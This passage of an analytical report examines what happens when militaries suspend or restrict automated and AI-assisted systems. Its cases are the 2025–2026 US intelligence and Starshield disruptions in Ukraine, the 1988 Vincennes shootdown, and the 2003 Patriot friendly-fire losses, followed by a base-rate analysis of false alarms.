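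Russia's October attack on Kyiv brought about ten missiles per wave. If ten arrived together, one officer would have 1.5 seconds for each. Ten officers could each spend 15 seconds on one missile, minus the time they needed to agree on who was handling which. Adding more officers would not raise the limit above 15 seconds.

Better sensors would help more than better training. If the radar picked up the missile at 200 kilometers, the officer would have 65 seconds, enough for a quick check. Early warning from an ally could do the same.

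Hawley criticizes Patriot's automation, but he also warns that people who distrust the system and supervise it too closely in a large missile attack could become overwhelmed and keep it from responding as it needs to. If a ballistic missile defense system becomes suspect, the realistic fallback is therefore other software, such as an earlier version that the crews trust. People can still sound the sirens and get civilians into shelters, which saves lives but does not protect power stations.

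Drones rarely arrive this fast. A propeller-driven Shahed flying at 180 kilometers per hour takes 20 minutes to cover 60 kilometers, and a jet-powered one flying at 600 takes six. Both leave time to assign a weapon by hand, if there are enough officers. Against jet-powered drones, time is short mainly in the last few seconds of the interception.

The main obstacle therefore depends on the job:

| Job | Main obstacle to manual work | What would help |
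| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizing drones by sound | Too few people; perhaps 1,400 listeners per shift | Recruits, or fewer microphones in the most important places |
| Flying bombers or cargo drones without group control | Too few pilots | About three months of training, if there are recruits |
| Flying interceptors at slow drones by hand | Few obstacles today, apart from weather | Regular practice |
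| Checking Patriot's identification of aircraft | Skill | Several years in the job |
| Targeting without Maven | Too few analysts, and probably fading skill | More staff and practice with older methods |
| Intercepting ballistic missiles | Speed | Earlier warning, or other software |

### Practice without the system

In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, a manual method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, because satellite navigation was so much better. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack GPS. The new lessons took only a few hours, compared with a full course in the past.

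The method works as a fallback because it needs no signal that an enemy could jam. A skilled navigator can find a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough for crossing an ocean but not for guiding a missile. A few hours of lessons are easy to provide, but officers who take them will probably understand the method without being able to rely on it in a crisis. Regular use at sea would be better evidence that the fallback works than its inclusion in the curriculum.

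Armed forces also practice without satellite navigation. In early 2018, the US Air Force jammed GPS over its Nevada ranges during Red Flag, a large air combat exercise. Jamming shows which crews and weapons can operate without GPS, but it can also disrupt civilian flights over a much wider area, so the military has to limit when and where it jams. Telling crews to ignore their GPS would be easier, but they might not discover which other equipment depends on it.

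Simulators avoid that disruption, and Hawley and colleagues recommend regular sessions for tasks that operators no longer do by hand. But instructors can only simulate faults they have thought of, so a crew might pass every exercise and still do badly when the software fails in a new way.

Ukraine's mobile gun teams keep their skills because they aim by hand whenever drones come within range. But they still need the sensor network's warning. Without it, guarding a circle with a radius of 30 kilometers would take about 94 guns, each covering a strip 2 kilometers wide. With three soldiers per gun and three shifts, one ring around one city would need nearly 850 people. The guns also can't reach high-flying jets.

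Drone units could keep their manual skills by switching off the software on some ordinary missions. If pilots flew one strike in ten without terminal guidance, and CSIS is right that the software makes success three to four times as likely, the unit would lose about 7% of its hits. That loss would matter a lot during an assault, but less if pilots did their manual flights on quiet days or against less important targets.

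The same flights would give a minister a measured success rate for the fallback, as long as the unit picked them at random from comparable missions. Switching off the AI in a few air defense sectors on quiet nights would give a similar figure, but it would overstate how well the fallback would work in a mass attack, when the same officers would have many more tracks to sort.

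## The cost of a sudden cut-off, seen in the US intelligence suspension of March 2025

In March 2025, the United States stopped supplying much of the intelligence that Ukrainian forces used to aim long-range weapons and, by some accounts, to warn of air attacks. The pause lasted about a week. Ukraine could not choose what to switch off or when, as a government can when it tests its fallback on quiet nights. Most of what Ukraine lost was not AI, and nobody had suggested that the intelligence was faulty, but the pause gives some idea of what happens to an army that suddenly loses something its weapons and commanders rely on.

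### From the Oval Office to Jeddah

The dispute came into the open on February 28, when Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued in the Oval Office. The main events followed within two weeks:

- March 3: News emerged that the United States was suspending military aid, as UNN reported. A Ukrainian officer in Russia's Kursk region received his last American coordinate for a long-range drone strike the same day.
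- March 5: CIA Director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing. He attributed the decision to Trump's doubts about Zelensky's commitment to peace talks, according to Rickleton (2025), in *US Hits Pause On Intelligence-Sharing With Ukraine*.
- March 7: The press reported a statement by the NGA, the US mapping and imagery agency, that it had suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images bought by the United States.
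- March 11: At talks in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine said it was ready to accept a 30-day ceasefire if Russia did too. The United States agreed to lift the pause immediately, according to Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia’s Kursk*.

Sources disagree about when the pause began. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) dates it to March 3, which fits the experience of the officer in Kursk. According to Ukrainian News, The Economist's Oliver Carroll wrote that the Americans cut a link for alerts at 2 p.m. Kyiv time on March 5 and had already stopped sending targeting data for HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher.

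For some units, the pause may have started much earlier. Daily Herald's *US pauses sharing intelligence Ukraine uses for strikes on Russia*, a Washington Post report, quotes a Ukrainian officer who said that at least one HIMARS group had received no coordinates for targets more than about 40 miles past the front line for roughly a month. If he was right, these coordinates stopped before the argument in the Oval Office. A shortage of missiles could also explain the gap. Ukraine used such coordinates for ATACMS, long-range missiles that HIMARS can fire, and the United States had supplied only a limited number. If Ukraine was saving them or had used them up, the Americans may have had less reason to send targets.

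The scope of the pause is even less clear. One person familiar with it told the Post that it covered everything except information for protecting Ukrainian troops under attack. Two US defense officials told CNN that the United States had only scaled back intelligence for attacks on Russian forces (cited in Harward, Evans and colleagues, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 8, 2025*, 2025). But a person briefed on the pause told The New York Times that it also affected warnings of missile and drone strikes (cited in Euromaidan Press, *US intelligence sharing freeze deprives Ukraine of Russian strikes warning, NYT reports*). Valeriy Kondratiuk, a former head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said everything from the Defense Department had stopped, which leaves open whether other agencies kept sharing.

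### What each feed had done

The United States had supplied target information for many of Ukraine's long-range missile and drone attacks. Such information includes more than coordinates. Oleksii Teplukhin, who heads a Ukrainian AI start-up, said in The Kyiv Independent's *The Counteroffensive* that planners attacking an oil depot need to know what was there last week and exactly where its key equipment stands. Without it, Ukraine could still send drones to the depot, but they would be more likely to hit something unimportant.

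HIMARS and ATACMS strikes had disabled some Russian air defenses and forced Russia to move supply hubs hundreds of miles from the front. During the pause, HIMARS crews had to find targets with their own drones. Calder Walton, a historian of intelligence, argues in the Belfer Center's *U.S.-Ukraine Intelligence Sharing* that American weapons need American intelligence and that another country's intelligence cannot simply replace it. He is probably right about distant targets, which most drones can't watch for long, but the crews' use of drones suggests he overstates the problem for targets near the front.

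Launch warnings give civilians time to reach a shelter and let air defense crews know where to expect the missile. American data include the locations of Russian launchers and the likely times and places of strikes, according to a CNN report relayed by Kauno diena (2026). A Patriot battery can fire without this help, but its crew then has less time to prepare and may not know what kind of missile is coming.

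Satellites run by Maxar, an American company, could photograph key places every three to four hours. A Ukrainian soldier who works in intelligence told The Counteroffensive that the images let his side see a Russian convoy coming and prepare for it. Ukraine could still use images it had bought through its own accounts, and Kondratiuk didn't consider the loss critical, because European companies have satellites too. How much the loss mattered may depend on the target, since a day-old picture is good enough for attacking a bridge, but a convoy would probably have moved by then.

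Losing intelligence hurts an army sooner than losing arms deliveries, because it can stockpile shells but not the locations of next week's targets. Experts cited in AP's *Ukraine will struggle to strike targets inside Russia without US intelligence* thought Ukraine could withstand the suspension of weapons shipments for at least a few months.

### The retreat from Kursk

The most visible event of the week was Ukraine's retreat in Kursk, where its troops had held Russian territory since August 2024. Russia retook about 110 square miles (285 square kilometers) there between the Oval Office argument and the Jeddah talks, according to the Washington Examiner. By the morning of March 11, Ukraine held less than 200 square kilometers, according to *Collapse of Ukrainian defences in Kursk region. Day 1112 of the war* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. If both figures are right,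 Ukraine lost about 60% of its remaining foothold in eleven days.

Five senior Western and Ukrainian officials and officers told Time that the pause had helped Russian forces advance. Another source, in the Ukrainian government, said it had affected operations in Kursk most. These people wanted the intelligence restored, so they had some reason to stress the damage. Harward and colleagues, writing for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), saw no reports of HIMARS or ATACMS strikes in support of the troops in Kursk on March 7 or 8, but two days without reported strikes is only weak evidence that the launchers had no targets.

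Ukraine's position in Kursk was already failing before the pause. New Kontinent's *How Ukraine's Offensive in Russia's Kursk Region Unraveled* reports that by mid-February, Russian forces had come within five miles of the main supply routes into Sudzha, the chief town Ukraine held there. They attacked the roads with drones, many of them fiber-optic. OSW stresses that before Washington's decision, the Russians had already broken the Ukrainian lines northwest of Sudzha and brought the only supply route under fire. OSW leaves open whether the pause sped up their advance.

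Later assessments also differ. The Insider's *The Kursk gambit* concludes that the pause did not trigger the withdrawal but did affect precision rocket strikes. Baltic Sentinel's *Trump's Intelligence Cut Gave A Significant Momentum For Russian Troops in Kursk* gives the pause more weight. Both can be right if the retreat was already coming and the pause made it faster and more dangerous.

A rough comparison with the rest of the front suggests that a week without American intelligence was not enough to break a defense. Ukrainian forces regained some positions southwest of Pokrovsk that week, even though a serviceman there said that satellite service had "simply disappeared." They also held their recent gains in Toretsk, and the Russian advance along the Donetsk-Zaporizhzhia road was much slower than a few weeks earlier.

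But the comparison isn't entirely fair. OSW reports that the Americans were still supporting defensive operations on Ukrainian territory, and the soldiers in Kursk were on Russian territory, so they may have lost more intelligence than those near Pokrovsk. The pause probably made the retreat somewhat worse, but the evidence is too weak to show by how much.

### Air attacks during the pause

Interception figures are even harder to interpret. From the evening of March 4 to the morning of March 11, Russia launched 1,053 attack drones and decoys, according to Ukrainian data that OSW collected. Ukraine reported shooting down 644, while another 352 disappeared without causing damage. That leaves 57, or about 5%.

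Ukraine also reported destroying 36 of 81 missiles that week. By its count, it destroyed 34 of the 67 fired in a single attack on March 7, but only 2 of the 14 fired during the rest of the week.

Ukraine's low interception rate, two of 14, may reflect the type of missile rather than a collapse in its defenses. On the night of March 7–8, for example, Ukraine shot down the one cruise missile and neither of the two ballistic missiles. Ballistic missiles are hard to stop even with American intelligence, as Ukraine's results in November 2025 showed. A fair test would compare the same types of missile in the weeks before, during and after the pause. Even then, French Mirage fighters, which first joined the defense on March 7, could have made up for some of the lost intelligence.

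Russian missiles killed six people at a hotel in Kryvyi Rih on March 5 and 11 people in Dobropillia two days later. It is unclear whether the pause contributed to these deaths, because Russia was already hitting Ukrainian towns before it began and an American warning might not have reached the victims in time. Kasapoğlu's *Ukraine Military Situation Report* treated press reports that the pause had impeded air-raid warnings as unverified.

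### European and Ukrainian substitutes

France said on March 6 that it would continue to provide intelligence, but its satellites specialize in detecting electronic signals, so they could not fully replace American photographs. Ukraine had two satellites of its own and one from Germany. According to The Counteroffensive, the United States has nearly 250 military satellites, while the other NATO countries together have about 50.

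Ukraine could also rely on its own drones and radio intercepts. Meduza (2025) reported that Ukraine had at least three secret bases for intercepting Russian communications, which the Americans had helped to set up. Politico estimated that 80% of Ukraine's intelligence came from foreign sources, and most of that from the United States. That puts the American share above 40%, though volume is a poor guide to which information mattered most.

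It is unclear how much American intelligence other allies could pass on to Ukraine. Euromaidan Press, citing the Daily Mail, reported that the United States had told Britain to stop sharing American-derived intelligence with Ukraine. But a source familiar with NATO discussions told Politico that members could still share some of it, although they might share very little to avoid damaging relations with Washington.

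The substitute that relied most clearly on AI came from Safran.AI, a subsidiary of the French defense company Safran. It agreed to give Ukrainian military intelligence a platform for analyzing French satellite images, according to an Intelligence Online report cited by Harward and colleagues. The two sides signed at the end of February, before Washington confirmed the pause, so the agreement was not an emergency response. Such software can help analysts get more out of the images they receive, but it can't show them a place that no satellite has photographed. Ukraine's own fusion software presumably had the same limitation during the pause.

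Two Ukrainian officers told Time that Europe was unlikely to replace the American capability soon. They seem to have been right about launch warnings. *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different* (Lastovyria, 2026) reported 19 months later that Europe still had no solution.

### Comparing the pause with an AI stand-down

Some of the lost coordinates probably came from AI-assisted work, because the US military had used Maven to find Russian targets for Ukraine since 2022. But the pause also cut off the images, the intercepts and the analysts' judgment. If the Americans had switched off only Maven's AI, analysts could still have sent coordinates, though fewer or later. Losing the whole feed therefore probably did at least as much harm as losing only the AI behind it would have done in the same week. This doesn't show what would happen if Ukraine switched off its own AI, such as the software that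 recognizes drones by their sound.

The pause was also short. The HIMARS officer warned that Russia could move its supplies much closer to the front once the strikes stopped, which would speed up its assaults. Moving depots and using the extra supplies both take time, so most of this damage would have appeared after March 11. Walton called the loss of American intelligence catastrophic in the long term, while the people The Counteroffensive interviewed didn't regard the pause as an irreversible catastrophe. Both judgments are reasonable. The March pause is a better guide to the effects of shutting a system down for three nights of repairs than to those of withdrawing it for six months.

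The US suspension may overstate the harm that even a short stand-down would do, because a minister who switches off a Ukrainian system can choose a quiet night and try to keep the decision secret. In March 2025 the head of the CIA confirmed the suspension on television, and Russia intensified its attacks in Kursk within days. Harward and colleagues thought Russia might be trying to exploit the suspension.

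Ratcliffe said the pause would end once Zelensky had shown that he was committed to peace, so Ukraine could not end it by fixing a technical problem. Six days later, Ukraine accepted the American ceasefire proposal. The suspension of weapons deliveries was also putting pressure on Ukraine, so nobody can tell how much the loss of intelligence contributed to this concession.

### Threats and restrictions in late 2026

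The United States threatened to cut off intelligence again in October 2026. Trump's representatives told a Ukrainian delegation in Miami that sharing might stop unless Ukraine refrained from striking Russian oil refineries, according to a Financial Times report relayed in UA.News' *Zelenskyy thanked Trump for resuming the exchange of intelligence with the U.S*. Ukraine paused these strikes for a few days after Trump announced an energy ceasefire, but Russia kept attacking. Zelensky ended the pause on October 14 despite the threat, as Military Times' *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (2026) reported.

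By then, five ballistic missiles had already reached Kyiv, on October 12, before any alert from Ukraine's partners. Zelensky said in comments published on October 18 that sharing had resumed, according to Reuters' *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelenskiy says* (2026). But he also said another 16 had come without early warning in an attack that began the same night. Ukrainian officials suspected the Americans had withheld warnings for the first wave and restored them for the second, according to Drozdiak, McBride and Krasnolutska's *Ukraine suspects US restricting intelligence sharing on Russian Attacks*. On October 20, Zelensky again said the warnings had resumed.

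In 2025 the Americans had confirmed the pause, but this time they denied there was one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio insisted that nothing had changed, and the European Commission saw no sign of an interruption, according to tv3.lt's *JAV pareigūnas prabilo apie žvalgybos duomenų perdavimą Ukrainai*. There was also a plausible technical explanation, since partners sometimes fail to detect missiles launched from S-400 systems, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky on communications. As with a suspected software fault, Ukraine could see that something had gone wrong but could not establish why.

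Technical trouble is a less convincing explanation for the disruption to Starshield, the military version of Starlink. From October 13–14, Ukrainian terminals lost their connection above 100 miles per hour (about 161 kilometers per hour). Weather wouldn't cause a cut-off at such a round number, so somebody had probably set a limit, though it is unclear who. Trump denied ordering it, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, denied responsibility, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability*. Musk also accused Ukraine of breaking the terms of the commercial service by using it for drone strikes.

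The limit affected fast interceptors and the medium-range drones that strike Russian positions behind the front. Beskrestnov had apparently overlooked that it would also affect helicopters, which shoot down many ordinary Shaheds. About a week in, he wrote that they were losing an important data link because they fly faster than the limit (Інше ТВ, 2026). A minister's list of what depends on a system may have similar gaps, which a trial shutdown could reveal.

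By October 24, Starshield was working again at speeds above 400 kilometers per hour, according to Krasnolutska's *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after disruptions to military ops*. Lastovyria's newsletter reported that Ukraine's drone interception rate had fallen only minimally during the slowdown. That rate covers both slow drones and jet drones, so the drop for jet drones could have been larger.

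On November 12, Zelensky said the limit had been back for several days and some Russian strikes had got through because interceptors couldn't fly fast enough, according to Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina*. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Reports Starshield Limits; SpaceX Tells Axios It Made No Change* (2026) reported that SpaceX told Axios it had made no change.

The General Staff's figures are consistent with a moderate effect. The share of jet-powered drones that Ukraine stopped was six percentage points lower in the week of November 22–28 than in the first ten days of the month. The difference is too large to be due to chance alone, and it amounts to nearly 70 more of these drones getting through in the later week. But the limit may already have been in force for part of the earlier period, and by the end of the later week Zelensky was describing restrictions only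 over occupied territory. The weather and Russian tactics could also have changed.

Ukraine's medium-range attacks may have suffered more. Two sources in the military leadership told ISW that the Starshield disruptions had caused additional drone losses and forced some missions to be cancelled, according to UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations could make it harder to repel the Russian*.

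A Ukrainian diplomat in Washington, Denys Senik, said in late November that none of the main parties had been able to find out who decided on the restrictions. That made the restrictions harder to end than the pause of March 2025, when Ukraine knew whom to negotiate with and what they wanted. On December 2, Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said that American intelligence was arriving without delay but that the speed limits remained, according to European Pravda (2026). ERR's *Sõja 1743. päev* reported the same day that the disruptions were pushing Ukraine to look for alternatives to Starlink.

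## How the US Navy and Army restricted air-defense systems after fatal errors in 1988 and 2003

Ukraine lost American intelligence because of decisions made in another country, but the US military has had to make similar decisions about its own weapons. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and the Navy kept using the ship's combat system, Aegis. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets less than two weeks apart, and the US Air Force, which controlled the batteries, withdrew their permission to fire in the middle of the war.

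Aegis and Patriot are automated rather than AI-enabled, but commanders faced the same choice as a minister who doubts an AI system. The records of what went wrong are also unusually detailed.

### Iran Air 655

Aegis combines a long-range radar, computers that track many aircraft at once, and guided missiles. In July 1988, the Vincennes was one of the American warships in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. Iraq had mistakenly attacked the American frigate USS Stark the year before, and the Navy had since made clear that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack around the July 4 weekend. Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used.

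Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His report, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), combines the ship's data tapes with testimony from the crew. It gives roughly this sequence for the morning of July 3, in Greenwich Mean Time:

1. At 6:43, the Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats. One of the boats had shot at its helicopter.
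2. At 6:47, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar picked it up 47 nautical miles away.
3. At 6:50, the petty officer responsible for identification read a military IFF code on his console and announced a possible F-14. Another operator labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the large display in the command center.
4. At 6:51, the ship told its superiors that it would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. They agreed, but said to warn it first. An officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.
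5. At 6:52, the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles. Rogers held fire, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it.
6. During 6:53, at about 15 nautical miles, an operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending.
7. At 6:54, Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner about eight nautical miles from the ship, killing everyone on board, about 290 people.

The ship's computers had recorded a very different aircraft from the one the crew thought they were shooting at:

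| | What crew members believed | What the tapes recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFF | A military code that intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s | Only a code of the type that civilian aircraft use |
| Altitude at launch | About 7,800 feet and falling | About 12,950 feet and rising |
| Speed at launch | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Route | Veering toward an American frigate | Inside its assigned airway, 3.4 nautical miles from the centerline |

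The IFF error probably came from a range setting on the petty officer's console. When he selected the aircraft, he also set the distance at which his equipment checked for IFF replies, and this setting did not follow the aircraft. He left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so while the airliner flew toward the ship, his equipment was still checking for replies from Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground there probably replied. The tracking computers never attached the military code to the airliner.

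The false reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the operator's screen would have shown a steady climb. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure an F-14 was attacking that he unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit. Fogarty also considered whether the operator had simply mixed up the figures for distance and altitude. Some of the testimony probably describes what the crew saw after the launch, since one crew member's memory of 7,800 feet matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

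The displays made the error harder to catch. The large screens in front of Rogers showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time, so someone had to read that from a small display on a console. Rogers's air-defense adviser had one directly in front of him but passed on the reports without looking at it, according to General George Crist, who then led Central Command.

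The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged that the aircraft was no threat and turned to something else. Two members of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight carrying Muslim pilgrims. This is good evidence that the data were enough to reach the right conclusion, but it doesn't show that Rogers had time to reach it. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

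Ordinary air traffic was another reason to doubt that the plane was an F-14. Airlines had scheduled ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas that day, while the report lists eight F-14 patrols over the previous eight days. Some entries may cover more than one aircraft, but a plane leaving the airport was normally much more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. The gun battle made an F-14 more likely than usual, because Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a sea battle in April. It is unclear whether an F-14 became more likely than an airliner.

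### Why the Navy kept using Aegis

Fogarty concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the finding disappointed many critics of the Navy's shipbuilding. Fogarty was not independent, because he worked for Central Command, which oversaw American forces in the Gulf, but the tapes support him on the accuracy of the sensors. However, the system left altitude off the captain's main screen, and the military's own recommendations suggest that the design could have been better.

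Requiring human approval, the usual way to restrict an automated weapon, would not have saved Flight 655. A person had already considered the shot, delayed it and then turned the key. Fogarty therefore recommended changes to what people saw and practiced:

- The Navy should consider letting the large screens show altitude.
- It should look for a way to make the IFF setting follow the selected aircraft.
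- Crews should train against target drones that fly like airliners, close to simulated enemies.
- Radio warnings should give the aircraft's IFF code, position and altitude. The Vincennes had called an "unidentified aircraft" or an "Iranian fighter", so the airliner's pilots might not have realized that the ship meant them, even if they were listening.

He advised against changing the rules of engagement. His strictest proposal would have restricted other people's aircraft. He wanted the United States to tell Iran that American ships would presume most planes harmless only if they crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Crist rejected this because officials were already working on the matter through the International Civil Aviation Organization.

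Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered whether an Aegis cruiser should be in the Gulf at all. He strongly supported keeping one there because of the Silkworm, an Iranian missile that could hit a ship within seconds of being launched from shore. He argued that no other American ship could handle it as well. This is a fairly good argument. Withdrawing the cruiser would have prevented another mistake by its crew, but it would have made the remaining ships easier to sink.

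Crowe also said that officers should confirm important reports, such as a falling altitude, especially just before the captain fires. The air-defense adviser could have done this by glancing at his console, without weakening the defense against Silkworms. This safeguard is much less drastic than withdrawing the ship.

How much it would have helped is disputed. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. If Crowe was right, Rogers might have fired even if he had known the correct altitude. They also disagreed about blame. Crist sent the adviser a letter of censure, and the defense secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation.

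Aegis ships stayed in service. The USS Gettysburg, the cruiser in the friendly-fire loss of 2024, is one of them.

### The Tornado

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit. Hawley says Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 changed the Army's mind. The Army went on to rely on automatic mode despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war.

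In the 2003 war, Patriot units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no role against aircraft. They were also allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how this exception led to the first loss. On the night of March 22, a Tornado bomber returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend when its flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles available worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was known to have.

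The battery's equipment sent an encrypted IFF query and received no reply. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, and the cockpit gave no warning of some power failures, so the crew had no reason to suspect a problem. The battery could also have checked an unencrypted code that every coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. This check might also have failed if the jet's whole IFF had lost power, but the British board of inquiry still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

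The Patriot crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

The crew had followed their rules. The board thought if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

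Caplin (2004), the British defense minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based*, an MIT thesis, McCarthy (2013) stresses that the battery depended on one method of identifying friendly aircraft, which failed. He also argues that accidents can happen in complex systems even when no part breaks. The Tornado's IFF did break, but the broad criteria and the self-defense rule both worked as intended.

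Before the war, engineers could have narrowed the criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have. This would have made a mistake like the downing of the Tornado less likely while only slightly reducing the battery's protection.

### Launchers on standby

Two days after the Tornado loss, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, SpaceNews reported. Probably in the same incident, an American aircrew fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

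By then, Patriot units had begun to hold their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target. On April 2, the precaution misfired. Hawley's account runs as follows:

1. Radar interference produced the false missile track.
2. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready.
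3. He wanted them prepared to fire and had not yet decided that they should. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired.
4. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which has its own seeker and destroys a target by hitting it. The seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18.

According to The Register (2004), two Patriot missiles shot down the jet as it returned to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

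With the launchers on standby, the switch that prepared a launcher also removed the only block on firing, so an officer could not prepare a launcher without permitting it to fire. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that it prevents automatic engagements, as standby did, but requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. The launchers can stay ready while it is on.

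It is less certain that Weapon Safe would have saved White. The Army's board of inquiry found that the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch, and it recommended a reprimand. If the board was right, a request for consent would have given the director a good chance to notice the mistake. Hawley considers the board's finding hindsight bias and thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. In that case, the director might well have consented to shooting at a missile that looked real.

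Either way, the units could have found the flaw in the standby arrangement before relying on it. A crew could have put a false missile on a training simulator's screen, given the order to make the launchers ready, and seen what happened. A government that restricts a suspect system overnight should try the same kind of drill, using the exact words officers will use in combat.

### Four false alarms for nine missiles

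Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the 30 days of major combat, and Patriot units faced nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, a large share of the alarms would have been false even if the software had been accurate.

Suppose the software wrongly classifies one sortie in 10,000 as hostile and recognizes all nine missiles. The number of false alarms is

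41,000 × 1/10,000 = 4.1

and their share of all alarms is

4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31%

An engineer could truthfully say that the software is right about 99.99% of friendly sorties. A crew that sees an alarm would still face a chance of nearly one in three that the target is friendly. The share depends heavily on the error rate:

| Friendly sorties wrongly classified as hostile | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Share of alarms that are false |
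| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |

American Patriot units made 11 engagements, and two of them (18%) hit friendly aircraft, or about one loss per 20,000 sorties. Two events are too few for a precise estimate, and the true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 170,000 sorties.

The software's false alarm rate was probably higher than the loss rate, because the loss rate excludes alarms that did not lead to a shot, such as any involving the F-16. The sortie is also an imperfect unit, because one flight could pass several batteries or none, and the false missile of April 2 came from radar interference, not the F/A-18's flight path. The earlier estimate of hundreds of possible losses counted every potential encounter between a battery and an aircraft, so its error rate of 1 in 10,000 is much worse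 than the one used here.

Crews can be right to fire even when a high share of alarms are false. At 1 in 10,000, an alarm is about 69% likely to be a real missile. Under the firing rule, crews should then shoot unless hitting a friendly aircraft is more than about 2.2 times as bad as letting a missile through. Coalition commanders worried about chemical warheads, so some might reasonably have accepted those odds if they had no time to check.

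The same software's alarms would be far more reliable in a war with more missiles. If the enemy fired 9,000 missiles instead of nine, only about one alarm in 2,200 would be false, and if it fired none, every alarm would be false. A test result from one war is therefore a poor guide to how far a crew should trust an alarm in the next, and a restriction that was sensible for Iraq in 2003 could be a bad one for a country under heavy missile attack.

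### Patriot without permission to fire

After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its permission for every shot. Some batteries had poor communications even with their own battalion headquarters and could rarely have obtained permission in time, so Hawley considers Patriot to have been out of the fight.

No more ballistic missiles came, and the American Patriots fired no more shots in the war. The Air Force had effectively stood down the Army's main missile defense during an invasion and suffered no harm as a result. This case is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a state at war cannot stand down such a system.

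The good outcome depended partly on luck, as Hawley says. All nine missiles had come in roughly the first two weeks of the war. If Iraq had kept firing at that rate, about ten more would have threatened defended areas in the rest of the 30 days. The coalition could have lost many more people to one of them than the three aircrew it had lost to Patriot in the Tornado and the F/A-18.

But the outcome was not pure luck. American troops were close to Baghdad on April 2 and took the city a week later, so a forecast of ten more missiles would have been too high. The coalition was also flying more than 1,300 sorties a day. If commanders expected few missiles and many flights, they had a good reason to accept a weaker missile defense, much as a lull makes a shutdown less risky. Hawley's account does not show whether they reasoned this way.

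Who made the decision may also have mattered. The Air Force was responsible for the aircraft over Iraq, while Patriot was mainly meant to protect ground troops. An Army general with the same information might have accepted more risk to aircraft for protection against missiles. A government that leaves such a decision to one service should expect that service to give heavy weight to its own people's safety.

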